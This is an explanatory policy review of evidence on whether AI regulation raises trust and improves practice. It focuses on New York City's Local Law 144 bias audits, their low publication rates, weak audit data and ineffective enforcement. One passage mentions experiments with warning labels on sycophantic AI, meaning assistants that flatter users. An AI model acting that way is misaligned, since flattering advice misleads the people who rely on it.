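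The word "trustworthy", which EU policy often uses for AI, can itself affect how people see the technology. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. The choice of word did not significantly change how people judged three specific situations, but those who read about "trustworthy" AI thought the technology would be easier to use and were more likely to see it as benevolent. Seeing it as benevolent is a mistake, because a car's software has no goodwill towards its driver.

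Almost all of this research concerns patients, job applicants and consumers. Business buyers may respond differently, because they have lawyers, can ask for test results and may face fines of their own. German companies said in interviews that customers asked how they were complying with the AI Act. But buyers may ask for proof of compliance to protect themselves from liability, without trusting the product more. An experiment in which purchasing managers choose between certified and uncertified software would help to separate trust from concern about liability.

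### Did the GDPR raise trust?

The GDPR is a test of the same claim outside the laboratory. Its supporters also expected it to raise trust, because it gave people rights over their data and threatened companies with large fines. In *Did the GDPR increase trust in data collectors?* (2021), Paul Bauer and colleagues surveyed a panel of people in Germany around the time the law took effect, and ran an experiment in which some participants received information about the law. Neither gave evidence that the GDPR had increased trust in the organisations that collect data.

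The experiment told participants about the law, so not knowing about it can't fully explain the lack of an effect. People may have doubted that anyone would enforce the law, or the short description may have reminded them of how much data companies collect.

This result is less encouraging than those from the medical experiments, and it may be a better guide to the AI Act. The GDPR, like the Act, is a broad law that applies to thousands of organisations, while FDA approval concerns a particular product that someone has examined. Knowing that the law requires companies to handle data properly is less reassuring than knowing that a regulator has checked a specific device. Most providers of high-risk AI for listed uses will assess their own systems, so the Act will often offer only the weaker assurance. However, the German study covers only one country around the time the GDPR took effect, and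 trust could have grown later as authorities began to impose fines.

### Does more trust lead to more use?

Experiments offer some support for the third step, but mostly from what people said they intended to do. In the study by Bracic and colleagues, features that raised trust also made people choose a visit more often. In the three experiments by de Almeida and colleagues, the label's effect on intended use disappeared once they took trust into account, as we would expect if the label worked through trust.

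That analysis can't prove that trust caused the intention to use the system. The researchers randomly assigned the label but not the level of trust, and people answered both sets of questions within minutes of each other. Someone who has just rated a system as competent will probably also say they would use it, if only to be consistent.

The features that make patients trust a device can differ from those that make them willing to use it. Regulatory approval was the most important feature when patients told Zhu and colleagues which device they would trust. It ranked fourth when they said which they would use, and oversight by their own doctor ranked first. A patient may believe that an approved device is safe and still prefer one that her doctor checks.

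More worryingly, the warning labels on sycophantic AI slightly reduced people's trust in it but had limited effect on how far its advice influenced them. The strongest effect was a fall of 0.18 standard deviations in moral trust, which put the average person who saw the warning at about the 43rd percentile of those who did not. People who saw the warning were also slightly less likely to say they would return to the system.

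Many people seem to use AI without waiting to trust it. Axios reports that nearly two thirds of Americans in the same survey used AI at least weekly, although 58% said they were either concerned about it or both excited and concerned. The share of EU firms using AI more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, before the high-risk duties applied. Distrust may still hold back particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, where a mistake is dangerous and people can often refuse. Non-developers in Baldwin and colleagues' survey also commonly gave distrust as a reason for their companies' limited use of AI. But if people already use a chatbot every day, a law that makes them trust it more won't increase their use much.

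### When is trust in regulated AI warranted?

The evidence so far concerns whether regulation increases trust, not whether people should trust AI more. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) explains that users often can't judge for themselves whether to trust an AI system, because it can appear highly accurate despite hidden defects in its reliability, safety or fairness. The title refers to the economic idea of a "market for lemons", in which buyers can't tell good used cars from bad ones and will pay only an average price, so owners of good cars stop selling. Regulation could keep careful companies in such a market, but only if someone enforces it.

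*Trust AI Regulation?* (2024) analyses this problem with game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others do. In its model, users decide whether to trust and adopt an AI system, developers decide whether to follow the rules, and regulators decide whether to enforce them. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) sets out the user's payoffs in a similar game. A user gets a benefit *b* from adopting a safe system, *ε × b* from adopting an unsafe one, and nothing from adopting neither. The number *ε* (epsilon) is at most 1 and can be negative.

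Suppose a safe system is worth 10 to a user and an unsafe one costs her 20, so *b* is 10 and *ε* is −2. If she can't tell them apart, and a share *p* of systems is safe, trust pays on average when

*10p − 20(1 − p) > 0*

which means that more than two thirds of the systems have to be safe. With *ε* at −9, as for a product that could injure her, the share would have to exceed 90%.

Whether developers make safe systems depends on the regulator. In the invented example below, following the rules costs a developer 3, and the fine for breaking them is 8 if the regulator enforces the law. Enforcement costs the regulator 2. The law and the fine are the same in both columns, but in the second the government pays the regulator 3 for enforcing the law.

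| | No reward for enforcement | Reward of 3 for enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator's payoff from enforcing | −2 | +1 |
| Regulator's payoff from looking away | 0 | 0 |
| **Regulator's best choice** | Look away | Enforce |
| Developer's payoff from following the rules | −3 | −3 |
| Developer's payoff from breaking them | 0 | −8 |
| **Developer's best choice** | Break the rules | Follow the rules |
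| **Payoff of a user who trusts the system** | −20 | +10 |

A user who trusts AI because a law exists loses 20 in the first column and gains 10 in the second. In the first column, she would do better to ignore the law and avoid AI. So a law justifies trust only if the regulator has a reason to enforce it.

A regulator can give developers enough reason to follow the rules by checking only some of them. If following the rules costs a developer 3 and the fine for breaking them is 8, following them costs less on average when the chance of a check is above 37.5%. Raising the fine to 12 lowers that threshold to 25%. But if the government rewards the regulator only for catching offenders, a regulator that gets everyone to follow the rules loses its reward and may stop checking.

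*Trust AI Regulation?* examines two ways to give regulators a reason to enforce. In one, governments reward regulators that do a good job. If the AI isn't too risky, this leads some developers to build trustworthy AI and some users to trust it. In the other, users trust AI only when the regulator has a record of effective enforcement. This also leads to trustworthy AI if enforcement isn't too expensive. But users need to know how well the regulator performs, and they may not even know which rules exist.

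The game models incentives and doesn't measure how real users or regulators behave. Real users can also check a system themselves. In *Trust or Check?* (2026), users deal with the same developer repeatedly and choose when to adopt its system and how often to monitor its output. In this model, strong punishment makes safe development more attractive in the long run, while weak enforcement lets unsafe development persist or even dominate.

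Certification may make people check an AI system's output less. According to a summary of *Certified But Imperfect*, an online study in which 644 people used AI to identify bacterial infestations, certification at first raised trust and made participants less vigilant. Both effects weakened once participants had used the system and seen how reliable it was. Experience can correct misplaced trust when errors are easy to see, as they may be in a repeated laboratory task. It helps a job applicant much less, because she encounters the software once and never learns whether it judged her correctly, so she depends almost entirely on the regulator having checked it.

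## Does regulation make development practice fairer?

A company can respond to a rule by changing its system or by changing only what it writes about the system. For example, a recruitment firm whose software rejects too many women could find the problem, retrain the model and test it again, or it could just write a fairness policy and file it. A regulator who reads documents may not be able to tell the difference, but only changing the system helps applicants or gives anyone a better reason to trust the software.

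Surveys can't show which response is more common. Managers who gave more importance to safety after reading about AI laws had not changed any product, and the developers in Baldwin and colleagues' survey who often considered ethics may have done so without any rule in mind. The best evidence on conduct comes from New York City, which has regulated hiring software since July 2023.

### What New York's law demands

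Local Law 144 was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial AI systems. It covers "automated employment decision tools", programs that score, rank or sort people who apply for a job or promotion. An employer may use such a tool for a job in the city only if it does three things:

1. It makes sure that an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year.
2. It publishes a summary of the results on its website.
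3. It tells candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days ahead, that it will use the tool and what the tool assesses.

The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The audit must cover sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability. The duties fall on the employer, not the vendor that built the software.

Local Law 144 also doesn't require an employer to act on the results, so an employer can publish an audit with terrible results, keep using the tool and still comply. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, confirms this but notes that other laws against discrimination still apply.

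### How to calculate an impact ratio

The auditor first works out each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants that the tool moves forward. The group's impact ratio is then

*selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group*

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) includes an invented example with 2,571 applicants, from which these four groups come:

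| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic women | 190 | 82 | 43.2% | 0.83 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

American officials use the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination worth investigating. In the city's example, only Native American women have a ratio below 0.8. But if the tool had selected eight of them instead of seven, their ratio would have been 0.90. Because results for small groups are so unstable, the city lets auditors leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Auditors could therefore leave out the only ratio below 0.8, although the summary would still have to give that group's selection rate.

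For tools that give scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. This can hide bias at the top of the ranking. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is a perfect 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, women's chance of an interview is a quarter of men's.

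### What employers published, and what silence means

In late 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The resulting study, *Null Compliance* (2024), found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice. Most of the employers came from a list of those that hire Cornell graduates, so the results may not apply to shops or warehouses.

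The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. The data therefore don't show that about 95% of these employers broke the law. Two employers could use identical software, and only the one that gives the score the most weight would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and applicants have no formal way to challenge that decision.

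An employer with no audit on its website may not use such a tool, may not know about the law, or may have decided that its tool is exempt. It may still be looking for an auditor, or it may have an audit that it has kept private or posted where nobody can find it. It may also send its notices by email. The researchers call this situation "null compliance", in which outsiders can count the employers that complied but not those that broke the law. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

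Employers also have a reason to hide a bad result. The researchers put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day, although the law does not specify whether violations are counted per tool, per applicant or per job posting. A discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published audit with low ratios would help the people suing. One employer had removed an audit with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search. Several auditors interviewed for *Null Compliance* said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

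### What the published audits are worth

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the Cornell sample were below 0.8. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all the audits they could find up to November 2024. Their results were much less favorable, with at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the 116 audits.

These results conflict less than they seem to. An audit contains many ratios, so a large share of audits can contain a low ratio even when few ratios are low. The 386 ratios in the Cornell study came from 13 reports, and the nine low ones could have come from as many as nine of those reports. Some low ratios will also be due to chance in small groups.

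Missing data are a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and some audits lacked this information for far more people than they had it for. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by assuming that all the unknown applicants belonged to a single group. Take a group with 100 known applicants, of whom 45 were selected, when the most selected group has a rate of 50%. The reported impact ratio is 0.90. If 50 more applicants of unknown background all belonged to this group, its selection rate would lie between

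*45 ÷ 150 = 30%* and *(45 + 50) ÷ 150 = 63%*

and its impact ratio anywhere from 0.60 to 1.27. With this method, 70% of the ratios they could check might really have been below 0.8. The assumption is extreme, as they acknowledge. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

A few audits contained no information about bias. Employers without enough real data may use test data, and 16% of the audit reports did so. The city set no requirements for this data, and some of these auditors generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores follow the same distribution for every group, so the software will appear unbiased in such an audit even if it is biased.

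Some of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on these issues, but they published their data and code for others to check. They report that vendors and employers based broad claims on weak audits. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", though the public version apparently didn't give the number of applicants in each group.

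### What official reviews found about enforcement

The city relied mainly on complaints to find violations, but an applicant can hardly complain about a missing audit if she doesn't know the employer used a tool. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) told the city council that her agency had few complaints, had no expertise in AI or discrimination, and had received no new resources when the law passed. She called the agency's approach "education-first".

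In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the agency's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the state auditors phoned the city's hotline with test complaints, and 75% of their calls never reached the right agency. The city had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies.

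Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that all 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published an audit. The check therefore left out employers that had published nothing, where the worst violations are likely to be. The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this isn't reassuring because the agency had hardly looked for any.

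The city accepted ten of the state's 13 recommendations in full, but declined to set up a process for finding violations without complaints. Timko and Schmidt report that the law allows such a process, whereas *Null Compliance* had stated that the agency lacked the power. (Their employer, DCI Consulting, sells bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.)

Enforcement may be changing. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) says the agency has more money, more staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission and takes a more aggressive approach. However, the agency could spend the extra money enforcing its many other laws. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how automated hiring tools affect employees, which may eventually show more than the audits have.

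### Did anyone change their systems?

One employer told the Cornell researchers that it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York because of the law. This change may not have made hiring fairer, since human recruiters discriminate too and nobody has to audit them.

Auditors give a more hopeful account. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 17 auditors and other experts. One compared clients' reactions to the stages of grief. Clients first insisted that they must have supplied the wrong data, then despaired, and finally accepted the result. Some clients who had been reluctant to share data gave full access once the first results suggested a problem. Several auditors had helped clients do more than the law required, for instance by training staff in AI ethics or improving data management.

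The auditors sell these services, and two found the extra work more lucrative than the audits, so they had reason to describe it as worthwhile. They also described abuses. One client had no data on gender and assumed that half its applicants were women. Another auditor said someone acting in bad faith could easily pick the rows of a dataset that "would give stellar results".

Nobody knows whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination. To find out, researchers would need comparable results from the same tools over time. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 follow-ups to only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023, and the auditors often chose their data differently in the second year.

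The EU AI Act provides even less evidence, because its transparency duties have applied only since August 2026. Many organisations have signed the code on marking AI-generated content, but someone would have to test their products to see whether they follow it.

### Ethics staff and the limits of their leverage

Practitioners in many of the studies reviewed by Deng and colleagues used legal risk to get money and time for ethics work. The New York audits had a similar effect in some companies. One expert told Groves and colleagues that his firm presented the law to clients as a "golden opportunity to change things in your organization". Another said the document produced for an audit helped ordinary staff see that they were entitled to a say in how their company used AI.

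But a company can create a committee without giving it influence over products. McCormack and colleagues interviewed 15 professionals, three of whom described AI councils or steering committees with members from several departments. All three reported too little time or money for testing and reducing bias. Across the interviews, bias testing was typically informal and depended on the interest of individual employees. A senior data analyst said that when fairness conflicted with profit, the analysts presented several options and senior managers chose among them, mainly on financial grounds.

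The analyst's account shows that a legal duty to test gives ethics staff a good argument for running the test, but doesn't help them argue for fixing the model if the law attaches no consequence to the result. Local Law 144 requires only the test. The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to reduce the risks they find, which should strengthen the position of ethics staff if someone checks that providers comply.

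An older survey of practitioners by Oldfield, who has since created an accreditation scheme for them, found an attitude that works against such staff. Some respondents thought it acceptable to save money on proper process and pay for public relations if something went wrong. A fine is unlikely to change their minds unless it costs more than the public relations.

### Do common rules protect careful firms or large ones?

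Supporters of regulation argue that careless companies can undercut careful ones without it, and that regulation stops this. Oldfield's findings support the first claim. She reports that most small companies don't want to pay to study the effects of their models, because they can launch without these studies unless regulation requires them. A company that does pay is then at a disadvantage.

Local Law 144 did little to remove that disadvantage and may have increased it. An employer that published an honest audit paid the auditor, gave potential plaintiffs evidence and joined the list of companies the city checked, while one that declared itself exempt avoided all of this. New York is a good example of what the practitioners meant when they told researchers that an unenforced law punishes careful firms, although they were talking about Europe.

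Opponents argue that common rules entrench large companies. The evidence for this is stronger, though it comes from other laws. Both the GDPR studies and the cost estimates for the AI Act suggest that the burden falls most heavily on small and young firms.

Cost does not seem to explain why so few companies have published audits in New York. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, although nearly all of these companies use software to track applicants. Companies of that size can easily afford an audit. Some may not hire in the city or may use software that the law doesn't cover, but if money were the main obstacle, many more of them would probably have published one.

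The city also let employers share costs. Several employers that use the same tool can rely on one audit if each contributes its own data, and an employer that has never used the tool can rely on other employers' data. If 40 employers split a hypothetical $20,000 audit equally, each pays $500. But shared audits are less informative, because readers often can't tell how much of the data came from the employer whose website they are reading.

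New York's law puts the burden of compliance on employers, so small employers have the most reason to complain. The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers, whose compliance work then serves all their customers. This helps small companies that buy hiring software but hurts those that make it.

A well-enforced rule could stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones and still favour large firms. If two start-ups both have to test their software, neither can undercut the other by skipping the tests, but a much larger rival can more easily afford them. Simpler procedures for small firms reduce the larger firm's advantage, but if they also reduce testing, careless small firms can undercut careful ones again.

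### Which features of a rule matter

Local Law 144 had several weaknesses, and its record shows how each one let employers comply only on paper or not comply at all. Because the weaknesses were all present at once, it isn't possible to tell from that record which did the most damage.

Groves and colleagues found that industry lobbying narrowed the definition of a covered tool in New York City's Local Law 144 until most companies considered theirs exempt. Business groups still want narrow rules. Tomkowitz (2026), in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, argued for the US Chamber of Commerce that the city's newer AI bills define their terms too broadly and would burden small businesses. He also argued that a city should set clear standards before enforcing them, which is hard to dispute after Local Law 144. But a narrow definition isn't necessarily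 clear. "Any software that scores job applicants" is broader than the law's definition and much easier to apply. Under the AI Act, a provider that claims an exemption for a listed use must document the claim, so regulators can examine it. A company that posts no audit under Local Law 144 leaves them no such record.

Outside auditors can check only what others let them see. Vendors often withheld data from the New York auditors or cited confidentiality agreements, and the law didn't require them to cooperate. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the city's rules don't specify whether an audit should cover the tool alone or the whole hiring process, and that they let auditors decide what evidence to collect. Another weakness is that clients pay the auditors. Some of McCormack and colleagues' interviewees described auditors who discussed their findings with the client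 before the official report. The AI Act relies on self-assessment for most of the uses it lists, which will not solve these problems.

A large fine deters little if employers don't expect to pay it. When an audit costs $20,000 and the maximum fine is $547,500 a year, skipping the audit saves money on average unless the chance of paying the full fine is above about 3.7%. The threshold is higher for an employer that expects a bad result, because publishing that result could also lead to a lawsuit.

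The city gave the job of regulating to an agency with no expertise in the subject and no extra money for the work. The agency could have consulted the city's technology office when it judged audits but, according to the state auditors, largely failed to do so.

The city's larger enforcement budget may help show which of these explanations is right. If many more employers publish audits while the definition stays the same, weak enforcement was probably the main problem. If inspectors visit and most employers can still show that the law doesn't apply to them, the problem was the definition.
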